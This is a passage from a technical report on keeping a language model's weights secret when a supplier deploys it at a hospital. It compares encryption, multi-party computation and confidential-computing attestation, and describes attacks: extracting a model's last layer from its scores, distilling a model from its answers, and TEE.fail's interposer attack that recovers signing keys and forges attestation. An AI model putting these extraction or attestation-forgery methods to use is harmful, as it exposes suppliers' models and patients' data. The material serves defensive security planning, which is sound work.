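These attacks need very precise numerical outputs and simple networks. Nobody has copied a whole large language model exactly by querying it, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports extracting the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 each. That layer turns an internal list of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a score for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so the scores can vary in only a few thousand independent directions. An attacker who collects enough score lists can count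 the directions to find the model's width, then work out the layer's matrix up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. A supplier is less able to do that at the hospital if the hospital controls the serving software and can read the full scores.

Most people who copy a large model use distillation, training another model on its answers, because they do not want its exact weights. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

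A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher outside the subjects it was trained on, which limits the damage when the teacher is a general model. This protects the hospital supplier much less, because its model has only one speciality. A hospital that produces 50 discharge letters a day has 1,000 pairs of records and letters after 20 days. Letters may need more examples than mathematics did, but the hospital can keep collecting them through normal use of the model, so its queries would not look unusual.

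### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data it cannot read. Buterin's *Introduction to Fully Homomorphic Encryption* gives the example of a spam filter whose maker wants to keep the filter secret, while the customer wants to keep their emails secret. The customer encrypts the emails, the maker runs the filter on them without decrypting them, and the customer decrypts the result.

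CKKS is the encryption scheme most often used for neural networks. It encrypts a message *m* as a pair (*c*₀, *c*₁) with *c*₀ = −*c*₁*s* + *m* + *e*, where *s* is the secret key, *c*₁ is random and *e* is a small random error (Kun, 2026, *CKKS*). All of these are polynomials, but whole numbers are enough to show the idea. In this example, only remainders after division by 1,000 count, the hospital's key is 7, and messages are multiples of ten.

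1. To encrypt 20, the hospital picks a random number, 123, and an error, 1. It computes −123 × 7 + 20 + 1 = −840, which has the remainder 160, and sends the pair (160, 123).
2. The supplier multiplies both numbers by a weight, 3, and returns (480, 369). It has learned nothing about the 20.
3. The hospital computes 480 + 369 × 7 = 3,063, keeps the remainder 63 and rounds it to 60, which is 3 × 20.

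The error has grown from 1 to 3. If the supplier multiplies by 3 once more, the hospital gets 189 and rounds it to 190, although the right answer is 180. Real schemes leave far more room for error, but a deep model uses it up. A procedure called bootstrapping then brings the error back down while the data stays encrypted. Homeland Security Today's *DARPA Launches DPRIVE* attributes the massive computing overhead to this procedure. CKKS also offers only addition and multiplication, so engineers have to approximate a model's other operations with polynomials.

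In this arrangement the supplier holds the readable weights and runs the model, while the hospital holds the input and the key, and only the hospital learns the answer. This solves the hospital's privacy problem, but the model stays with the supplier. The supplier could instead encrypt the weights and send them to the hospital, which would run the model on its own records. The answer would be encrypted under the supplier's key. The hospital could add a random number to it, have the supplier decrypt the sum, and then subtract the number, so that the supplier learns nothing.

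In this reversed version, a dishonest hospital could extract the model's weights. The supplier cannot see what it is decrypting, so the hospital could add random numbers to the encrypted weights and send those instead. The supplier would then decrypt its own model for the hospital piece by piece. To prevent this, the hospital would have to prove with every request that it had run the model correctly, which adds another computationally demanding layer of cryptography.

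### Splitting the computation between two parties

Secure multi-party computation spreads the work over several machines without revealing the secrets to any of them. In the two-party form, the supplier splits each weight *w* into two random-looking shares that add up to *w*, and gives one to the hospital. The hospital splits each input *x* the same way and gives one share to the supplier. To add two secret numbers, each machine adds its own shares of them.

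To multiply *w* and *x*, the machines need shares, prepared in advance, of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *ab*. Neither machine holds the full value of any of the three. The machines then reveal *d* = *w* − *a* and *f* = *x* − *b* to each other. Because *a* and *b* are random, neither machine can work out *w* or *x* from *d* and *f*. Since *wx* = *ab* + *db* + *fa* + *df*, each machine can now compute its share of *wx* on its own. After the last layer, the supplier sends its share of the answer to the hospital, which adds the two shares.

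The hospital's machine does half the computing here without holding any readable weights. The supplier can also stop the model by refusing to take part. But the two machines must exchange messages at every layer, so this cannot work offline, and the fast protocols guarantee security only if both sides follow the rules. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a client who breaks the rules of several such protocols can extract the weights with far fewer queries than a black-box attack needs. Other protocols withstand such clients, but they are slower.

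| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can read the input | Who learns the answer | What the supplier does for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file, decrypted at the hospital | Supplier and hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Nothing |
| Homomorphic, encrypted input | Supplier | Hospital | Hospital | Runs the model |
| Homomorphic, encrypted weights | Supplier, if the hospital is honest | Hospital | Hospital | Decrypts a masked answer |
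| Two-party computation | Supplier, if the hospital follows the protocol | Hospital | Hospital | Computes half of every layer |

### How slow it still is

Speeds have improved a great deal, but from a very low base. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported that three servers running multi-party computation needed about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) needs only two parties and took on the order of ten minutes per token on ordinary processors. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used homomorphic encryption to process 128 tokens in about ten minutes on one graphics processor, but with BERT-base, an old model of 110 million weights that classifies text and does not write it.

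The best of these figures for a text-generating model comes from *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park et al., January 2026), which ran Llama-2-7B under CKKS on eight consumer graphics cards. The model took 85 seconds to read the prompt and then 33 seconds to generate each token, with only the last 128 of up to 4,096 prompt tokens encrypted. At that speed, a 500-token discharge letter takes more than four and a half hours. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the supplier's 70-billion-weight model would need almost two days.

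A delay of 33 seconds per token is too long for a ward where clinicians wait for the text. Slow processing may be acceptable for a small classifier that runs overnight on very sensitive records. None of these methods limits what the hospital can learn from the answers, although the delay does slow distillation.

### Whether Anthropic's lattice results break these schemes

Homomorphic encryption relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The underlying problem, learning with errors (LWE), is to find a secret from many equations that each contain a small error. CKKS and other efficient schemes use a structured version called Ring-LWE, which replaces large random matrices with polynomials. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an AI model, that attacks some versions of this structured problem. For a lattice built from *k* blocks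 of size *n*, CIRG gives the algorithm's running time as roughly *n* to the power of poly(*k*) · log *n*. For fixed *k*, that grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected.

Most of the commentary concerned the new US encryption standards, which the attack does not break. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of two of them. Those standards keep *n* at 256 and add security by raising *k*. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the attack needs extremely large *n*. These findings are less reassuring for homomorphic encryption, which typically has *k* = 1 and *n* in the tens of thousands, closer to the conditions that favour the attack. CIRG's estimate does not cover homomorphic encryption.

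Specialists differ in tone more than in substance. Before seeing the paper, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though plain LWE apparently still can. In a later update, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he stressed that the computation required also grows exponentially with the number of blocks. This growth helps protect the standards but does little for schemes with a single block. Buterin lists CKKS as affected and GSW, a very inefficient scheme based on plain LWE, as unaffected (CryptoPotato, *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whose company sells homomorphic encryption, says that threatening today's deployed systems would take astronomical resources, and that the research does not improve any known attack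 by ordinary computers on mainstream schemes (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). However, CIRG mentions separate work, based on an OpenAI result, that in theory slightly speeds up attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices.

The results weaken the long-term case for efficient homomorphic encryption, although they do not break it today. If the hospital encrypts its inputs, an eavesdropper could store them and decrypt patients' records decades later, when they may still be sensitive. If the supplier instead encrypts its weights and leaves them with the hospital, the weights could be decrypted later, but they will probably be obsolete by then. Multi-party computation that uses only random shares does not depend on lattices, although many fast two-party protocols, including BumbleBee, use lattice encryption for some steps.

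### Why nobody can prove that they deleted a file

When the contract ends, the supplier will want proof that the hospital has deleted the weights, but no message from the hospital can prove it. A dishonest hospital could copy the file to another disk, delete the original, and send whatever certificate an honest hospital would send, because copying ordinary data leaves no mark on the original. A signed statement or deletion log is therefore useful only as evidence in a later lawsuit.

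Small devices are a narrow exception. If the supplier knows that a sensor has exactly 64 kilobytes of memory and no way to send data elsewhere, it can fill that memory with random data and ask for it back. The sensor can return the random data only if it has overwritten the old contents. Perito and Tsudik proposed this in 2010, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. The method does not work against a hospital that can buy another disk and keep the old contents there.

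Quantum physics could prevent the copying that ordinary software allows, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state perfectly. Aaronson's *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2009) proposed giving the customer a program in the form of such a state. The customer could run it on any input but could not turn it into two working programs. If the customer returned the state, the owner could check it and confirm that the customer no longer had the program.

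Aaronson showed that quantum copy-protection is possible for any function that nobody can learn from queries, but only in an idealised setting where everyone can use a special quantum black box. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) needs only an ordinary black box, which obfuscation might one day imitate. In *Secure Software Leasing*, Ananth and La Placa (2021) found that, under standard assumptions, some unlearnable functions cannot be copy-protected outside such idealised settings. Constructions without black boxes exist for particular cryptographic functions, such as those in *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025), but not for language models. Running a protected model would also take a quantum computer large enough to evaluate billions of weights, and the hospital could still distil the model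 from its answers.

Certified deletion, a related but weaker technique, lets the holder of a quantum ciphertext prove that they destroyed it. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) extends the idea to encryption that controls who may read what. The proof covers only a ciphertext that the holder has not yet decrypted. Once the hospital decrypts the weights to run them on an ordinary processor, they are ordinary data that it can copy.

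## Releasing weights to a customer's data centre through confidential computing

Under confidential computing, the supplier's key still goes to the hospital's machine, but only to a part of it that the administrator cannot read.

The protected part of the customer's machine is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer running on a real one. The program that manages it, called a hypervisor, can normally read all of its memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's processors prevent this. A small security processor on the same chip creates an AES key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. Data is then readable inside the chip but encrypted in the memory modules, and the hypervisor never has the key. If the hypervisor swaps pages of memory or puts back old ones, the hardware raises a fault. Intel's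 TDX works in much the same way, and recent NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) extend the protection to the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic.

A remote supplier cannot see whether these protections are switched on. For that reason, *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), a guide from the industry group Confidential Computing Consortium, counts a confidential virtual machine as confidential computing only if it has remote attestation.

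NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture combines these parts so that an owner can deliver a secret model to a customer's site. Its scope covers answering queries but not training or fine-tuning, so if the hospital wants the model adjusted to its own letters, the supplier has to do that elsewhere. A Kubernetes version follows much the same sequence with containers.

### Nine steps from image to answer

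The table adapts NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* to the hospital and adds signs of failure, most of them from NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*.

| Step | Check | Who can refuse | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier builds and measures the software image | Contents match the agreed build | Hospital, by declining to run it | An auditor's rebuild gives a different digest |
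| 2. Supplier encrypts the weights | Digest and signature of the file | Software in the virtual machine, when it fetches the file | Fetch or decryption error |
| 3. Supplier writes the release policy | Every approved measurement is on the list | Supplier's approvers | A sound machine gets no key because nobody registered it |
| 4. Hospital starts the virtual machine | Image, firmware, protection settings and GPU assignment | Hospital, or its launch software | Launch denied, with the missing setting named |
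| 5. Virtual machine collects evidence from processor and GPU | Both chips are in confidential mode | Drivers and attestation software | Device error, or no usable evidence |
| 6. Verifier checks the evidence | Certificates, revocation, freshness, measurements | Verifier, under the supplier's policy | Denial with a reason, such as an expired certificate |
| 7. Key service sends the key | Requester's identity and the verifier's result | Supplier | Denial with the key's ID and the policy version |
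| 8. Virtual machine loads the weights | The key opens the file | Supplier, by disabling the key beforehand | Decryption fails and the service never starts |
| 9. Virtual machine answers queries | The caller came through the approved gateway | Hospital | Connection or certificate error |

### Building the image and writing the policy

The image holds all of the virtual machine's software. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, it contains only the program that serves the model, the attestation software, GPU libraries, start-up code, certificate set-up and a health check for the service. Nobody can log in to it remotely. The hardware and start-up software measure each component in the boot chain, so a change to the kernel, a driver or the serving program changes the measurement. The key service then stops releasing keys until someone approves the new measurement.

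NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* also requires any component that can read the weights, prompts, answers or intermediate values to be within the attested boundary. Under this rule, the supplier's system prompt and safety filters belong inside the boundary. If they ran in a separate program on the hospital's ordinary servers, the administrator could edit or bypass them. Taken literally, the rule also covers the letter-writing program, which handles readable prompts, but NVIDIA assigns that program to an application developer working under the hospital's data policy. Leaving the letter-writing program outside the boundary does not expose the weights, but it may let the hospital's administrators read patients' records in the program.

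The encrypted weights can travel inside the image, lie on the hospital's storage or arrive from a server after start-up.

The release policy lists the values that the evidence must match. The supplier's policy might require a specific image digest, AMD security firmware of version 1.55 or later, a GPU in confidential mode and a machine identity registered to this hospital. The launch measurement also covers the number and type of virtual processors, so even a legitimate change, such as an administrator adding four processors for a busy week, will prevent the machine from getting its key at its next start.

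### Starting the machine and collecting evidence

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, each with about 96 GB of memory. The supplier's model fits on one of these GPUs and leaves about 26 GB for its working data. In this configuration, the hospital cannot divide a GPU between virtual machines, and all eight GPUs must be in confidential mode. The same limits would apply to its radiology software if that ran on the server's GPUs.

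The hospital's operating system may not be ready either. Ubuntu 24.04, a long-term support release, lacks the patches a host needs, which NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists as a gap in production readiness. The hospital would have to build patched packages, use a special build or move to a newer version.

Once the virtual machine is running, the verifier sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The attestation software gathers signed reports from the processor and the GPU, along with the measurements of the image, all bound to the nonce. The verifier needs both reports because a protected processor could otherwise pass the weights to an unprotected GPU. The nonce stops the hospital from recording evidence from an uncompromised machine and replaying it later from a compromised one.

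AMD derives the key that signs its reports from fuses set in the factory, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a private key fused into the GPU that no software can read. The verifier also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate. A hospital with no outside connection has to store the certificates and reference values locally beforehand, and a certificate revoked after that will keep passing the check until the hospital updates its store.

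Outsiders can check less of the GPU's part in confidential computing than of the processor's. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructed the system from scattered documents and experiments on the kernel module, its only open-source component, and used reasoned speculation for what the experiments could not test. Even with a correctly signed GPU report, both parties therefore still rely on NVIDIA's account of what the GPU does.

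### Sending the key and running the service

If the evidence passes, the key service confirms the requester's identity and sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel. If the key service is down, the model does not start because the machine cannot get the key. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so an outage should not interrupt a model that is already running. But a hospital that restarts its server during the outage would get no letters from the model until the service returned.

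Loading a model takes longer in confidential mode because the processor encrypts everything it sends to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured transfer speeds of 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode and 51.6 GB per second without it. At those speeds, the supplier's model would take 20 seconds to reach the GPU instead of about 1.4. Other tests in the same paper reached roughly 10 GB per second. The delay occurs only when the model loads.

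Administrators have to run the service without being able to look inside it. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets operators see figures on health, load, speed and errors, but not prompts, answers, keys or weights. In an emergency, the hospital can restart or replace the virtual machine but cannot log in to repair it. If a repair changes a measured component, the key stays locked until someone has reviewed and registered the new measurement. A supplier that promises a hospital round-the-clock service therefore needs someone on call at night who can approve new measurements.

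### Testing the refusals

Before sending the real key, the supplier should run the whole sequence with a test key and a model not worth stealing. One successful start shows little, because a key service that approved every request would also pass. NVIDIA's list of acceptance tests therefore consists mostly of attempts that must fail: an unapproved image, a changed processor count, a GPU outside confidential mode, an expired certificate, a disabled key, a remote login, and an attempt to dump the virtual machine's memory from the host.

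The completed configuration profile is weaker on this point because its validation section records only successes: the machine boots, attests, receives a test key and answers queries. NVIDIA's Kubernetes edition of the same template lists the tests that must fail. The supplier should ask for the results of those tests on the hospital's own server, with the denial messages as evidence, and repeat the tests after firmware updates.

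### What the architecture leaves uncovered

Several gaps in the design came up when the supplier and the hospital drew their security boundary. NVIDIA lists seven in total, and different parties at the hospital have to deal with them.

| Not covered | What it could mean at the hospital | Who can reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious image from the model provider | The supplier's software copies patients' records | Hospital, by review and a closed network |
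| Vulnerable serving code | A crafted query takes over the server inside the protected area | Supplier, by testing and patching |
| Logging by the application | Records accumulate in a log file | Hospital and the application's developer |
| Compromised attestation or key-release administrator | The key goes to a machine that anyone can read | Supplier, by requiring two approvers |
| Side channels | Someone infers secrets from timing or memory traffic | Chip makers and the supplier, in part |
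| Physical attack | Someone attaches equipment to the running server | Hospital, which may itself be the attacker |
| Denial of service | The hospital or an intruder switches the model off | Hospital, by running a spare machine |

Physical attack is the most awkward threat for a model owner. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design treats the company running the hypervisor as untrusted but depends on whoever houses the hardware not attacking the chips, and that in a cloud one company typically does both. The hospital also does both, and attacks such as TEE.fail have shown that someone with physical access to the running machine can break the protection. The design therefore protects the supplier well against curious or careless hospital administrators, but much less against a hospital that has decided to extract the model.

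### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open standard for the same exchange, called the Weight Custody Manifest. The model's builder signs a statement of the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the messages that follow:

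1. The protected workload asks a key broker for a single-use challenge.
2. The processor, and the GPU where the conditions require it, produce attestation evidence that binds three things together: the challenge, a measurement of the running workload and a transport key for this launch.
3. The broker checks the certificate chains, signatures, revocation status and freshness.
4. If everything matches the conditions, the broker seals the decryption key to that workload. Otherwise it sends nothing.

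The transport key prevents a relay attack that a nonce alone does not. A hospital administrator could relay fresh, valid evidence from a sound machine and wait for the reply on another. The broker would accept the evidence but encrypt the reply with the sound machine's transport key, so the other machine could not decrypt it.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of its software kit also gave identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds let an outsider confirm that the program came from the published source, but they don't show that the hardware protects confidential data.

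The public test suite has 91 tests at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). They all check the protocol's logic against synthetic certificate roots, which are made up for the tests rather than issued by AMD, Intel or NVIDIA. None of them covers the cryptographic verification of GPUs. A developer could presumably pass all 91 on a laptop without protected hardware. The quickstart demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key.

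This is reasonable for a test suite, since it should be easy for anyone to find a fault such as a broker accepting an expired certificate. A supplier that reads "91 of 91 passed" in a hospital's tender has learned that the broker's code follows the specification, but it still has to run the exchange on the hospital's own server, with real certificates and deliberate failures. Even then, as Help Net Security points out, a valid signature looks the same whether the signing key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

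The standard is a developer preview, so a supplier deploying it this year would be an early adopter. It would let a supplier with 40 hospital customers write its release conditions once, even if the hospitals bought from different vendors.

### What the protection costs in speed

Two sets of measurements on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips show in detail how much confidential mode reduces performance. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran each workload with confidential mode on and then off, using the same server with Intel TDX processors and eight B200 GPUs. NVIDIA tested the newer B300. Most of the tests used SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

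| Model and chips | Workload and configuration | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, one B200 | SGLang with patches for confidential mode; 1,024 tokens in, 256 out; 1 to 32 requests at once | −0.2% to 0.6%, within noise |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one B200 | Same software; ten mixes of input and output length; 32 requests | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, one B200 | SGLang as shipped; 16 to 64 requests | 34% to 39% |
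| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), four B200s | Patched SGLang; 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out; 32 requests | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | Same software and workload | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of runs |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | Same, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, B300s | NVIDIA's test with patched SGLang; 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out; 4 to 256 requests | 1.0% to 7.5% |
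| Two in-house models of about 41 and 43 billion weights, eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% |

In confidential mode, a GPU still does arithmetic at almost full speed. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from sending it instructions, because each batch of work the processor submits must cross an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per submission in confidential mode, about 12 more than the 3.45 it took without it. In one test with vLLM, another serving program, each round of token generation took about 185 submissions. That adds roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a round that otherwise took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of instructions and submitting them together.

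Unpatched SGLang lost even more performance, for a different reason. It normally copies the last token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy. The patches move the copying to a separate worker so that the GPU can continue. Using several GPUs adds another slowdown that no patch removes, because the GPUs encrypt the data they send each other. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight cut the loss by about half and still gave 94% of the throughput.

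NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a marketing document, promises that companies can move any model into a protected area without code changes. The model may well run unchanged, but judging by the 8-billion-weight test, a company that also leaves its serving software unchanged could lose more than a third of its capacity. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is also closer to the best of its own results than to the middle.

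The second row is the most relevant to the hospital. Its 72-billion-weight model is almost the size of the supplier's, and the mix with the worst result, 4,096 tokens in and 1,024 out, is close to that of a discharge letter, where a long record goes in and a page or two comes out. The supplier should plan for a loss of 5% to 10% and test its own workload. Neither source tested the RTX PRO 6000 in NVIDIA's example configuration, and Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the start-up of the virtual machine. Even so, a loss of a few per cent is small compared with the hours that homomorphic encryption would add to each letter.

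### Attesting a model's properties with PAL\*M

The methods described so far prove which software is running. The hospital may care more about the model, such as whether it is the version that passed the clinical tests or whether the supplier trained it on the data it described. The supplier could answer these questions by handing over the weights and the training records, but it wants to keep both secret.

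Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, propose attesting properties of this kind. A property here is a relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For example, "this model scored 94% on this test" relates an evaluation program, a model, a set of questions and a score. PAL\*M runs the operation inside a confidential virtual machine and proceeds as follows:

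1. Someone requests an operation and supplies a challenge, which shows later that the result is fresh.
2. The virtual machine reads the inputs and computes a digest of each.
3. It runs the operation on the processor and GPU, computes a digest of the output, and obtains the GPU's own attestation.
4. It puts these measurements into a field of the processor's report reserved for the software's own data. Intel's quoting enclave, a protected program, then turns the report into a signed statement that outsiders can check.

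The supplier could run its test on 2,000 discharge letters this way and send the hospital the signed result. The hospital learns the score and the digests but does not see the weights or the letters. If the supplier also builds its serving image to report the digest of the weights it has loaded, the hospital can check that the model on its server is the one that was tested. The method also covers fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) and chat sessions. A supplier that quantized the model after training could show that the weights it quantized were the ones the training produced.

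Large datasets were the main technical obstacle because they do not fit in protected memory. The training program fetches records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the host could alter a record between one reading and the next. An ordinary digest of the whole file does not work here because it depends on reading the records in sequence. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. In a simplified example, three records have the digests 412, 95 and 730, and the dataset's digest is the remainder when their sum is divided by 1,000. The sum is 1,237, so the dataset's digest is 237 in any order. If the host changes the second record and its digest becomes 96, the dataset's digest becomes 238. Real digests are far longer, so that nobody can find a false record that leaves the dataset's digest unchanged.

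The protocol added less than 11% to the time taken by common operations on a prototype with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Chantasantitam and colleagues set their efficiency goal relative to ordinary confidential computing, so this would add to the overheads in the table above. They also verified the protocol's security guarantees, under their assumptions, using Tamarin, a tool that searches a formal model for attacks.

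Those assumptions exclude physical attacks, which is a problem for the hospital because the supplier has a motive to fake the test score and would probably run the test on its own machine. The hospital could ask for the test to run in a cloud that neither side controls. It should also examine the test itself, since PAL\*M can prove that a score is genuine but not that the 2,000 letters resemble its own patients' letters.

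### Who should run the key-release service

The supplier or its delegate has to control the key service, wherever it runs. In NVIDIA's sequence, the supplier uploads its keys to a key-management system on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's example uses products from the security company Fortanix, which are available as an online service or for installation on site. In either case, NVIDIA gives the supplier control over the policy for model keys and the customer control over infrastructure and availability.

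An on-site key service keeps working when the hospital's internet connection fails, but it puts the keys in the hospital's building, even though they are meant to protect the model from the hospital. If the key service ran on an ordinary server, the hospital's administrator could read the keys from its memory and skip the attestation sequence. The supplier would need a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that stores keys) or another confidential machine, and would have to keep the administrative credentials itself.

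A service at the supplier's end avoids this problem and keeps one log for all 40 hospitals. But each hospital then depends on the supplier, and on its own connection, whenever a server restarts. An outside company could run the service if neither side trusted the other to do it, though that company's administrators could then release a key wrongly.

For the hospital in the example, the supplier should run the service on its own premises, keep a second site as a backup, and require two people to change the policy. If a restart is delayed, doctors can write the letters themselves for a few hours. A factory or ship that has to restart without a connection needs the on-site module, and its supplier must accept a greater risk to the keys.

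Because the supplier controls the policy, it also has power over the hospital's data. It could approve a new image that logs every prompt, and its own key service would accept that image. NVIDIA's *Introduction* states that both parties can verify the environment, so the hospital should run its own verifier and set its gateway to send records only to a machine whose measurements match the image the hospital has approved. The supplier still decides when the weights may be decrypted.

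### How the hospital can check sealed software for leaks

Asad and colleagues point out that attestation accurately identifies an image even if it contains a backdoor, so the hospital needs other evidence that the image is sound. If the hospital cannot look inside the running machine, it has to examine the software beforehand or control what leaves the machine.

The hospital owns the network, so that is the easier place to start. NVIDIA's configuration profile blocks the virtual machine from general internet access, but allows incoming queries from the approved gateway and outgoing connections to the key service, the store of software images and NVIDIA's certificate service. These outgoing connections are encrypted, so the hospital cannot tell whether a request for a key also contains a patient's record. The hospital can keep local copies of the images and certificates, so that the virtual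 machine needs an outside connection only to the key service.

The hospital can then open that route during start-up and close it before the first query. During start-up the machine has no patient data to send, provided that it kept nothing from its previous run. The hospital should therefore give it only temporary storage that is erased at shutdown. Closing the route does not work if the key service requires regular contact, and Fortanix's software does send periodic attestation signals. In that case the hospital needs an on-site key service or has to accept a small channel that it cannot read. A channel limited to one megabyte a day could still carry about 60 records of 4,096 tokens each.

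Information can also leave the hospital through monitoring data. The supplier decides which events its software reports, and the hospital decides whether to collect them. The hospital should send these events to its own logging system and inspect them before passing any to the supplier for support.

Examining the software takes more work. Besides source review and an outside audit, NVIDIA suggests a list of the software's components or a reproducible build. Source review and a reproducible build are most useful together. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement reads the source code, compiles it, and checks that the result has the same digest as the image the hospital will run. Without that check, the hospital might run a different program from the one the auditor read. The auditor does not need the weights.

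Each update restarts the process, which may take too long for a security patch. RAND's Level 3 allows seven days for critical patches, which is probably too short for a full audit. The hospital can have the auditor review only the changed lines and, in the meantime, rely on the closed network, which limits what the software can send out even if nobody has read the code.

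## Judging whether the hardware holds against the person who owns it

Auditing the build and closing the network protect the hospital from the supplier, but the supplier's protection depends on a processor that the hospital owns and can physically reach. Server TEEs rely on whoever houses the hardware not to attack it. That is reasonable when the host is a large cloud company with guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, but in a customer's private cloud the operator is the party the model owner wants to keep out.

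*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) found the same problem in blockchain networks, which use TEEs so that members don't have to trust each other's operators. Many of these networks admit any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is.

### How TEE.fail gets keys out of encrypted memory

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues showed that someone in physical possession of a server can extract keys from its encrypted memory. They placed a device called an interposer between the processor and a memory module to record the data passing between them. That data is encrypted, so the attack relies on a weakness in how server processors encrypt it.

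SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects single programs, originally ran on PCs. It varied its encryption with every write but could protect only 512 MB. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel switched to deterministic encryption, in which the ciphertext depends only on the key, the memory address and the data. AMD's encryption is also deterministic. An attacker can therefore see when a program writes the same value to the same address again, even without decrypting it. For example, if a program writes 0, 1 and 0 to one address, the device might record 7F3A, C210 and 7F3A. An attacker who knows the first value then also knows the third.

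This is enough to recover a signing key. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, every signature uses a fresh secret number *k*. Programs often process *k* a few bits at a time and use each piece to pick an entry from a small table. With four-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups. The attacker records the 16 ciphertexts as the program fills the table, then matches each lookup to one of them, which reveals *k* piece by piece. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, where *s* = (*h* + *rd*)/*k*, *h* is a digest of the message and *d* is the private key. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime. Anyone who knows *k* can compute *d* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r* from a single signature.

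Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, as the hospital's administrators already do.

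In the most serious result, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys. The machine had the status "UpToDate", the highest that Intel's attestation gives. With the extracted key, they could sign any report on any computer, even one without a TEE.

The researchers then presented the NVIDIA attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own. This let a program for chatting with a language model pass NVIDIA's check while running without any TEE protection. The attestation was genuine, but nothing reliable tied it to the machine that presented it. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that NVIDIA's system relies on the confidential virtual machine to establish that link, and that the researchers could forge the virtual machine's report.

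Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from ordinary software inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the bus. The researchers do not report forging an AMD attestation. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where such a device can reach them.

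### What each kind of failure means for the weights

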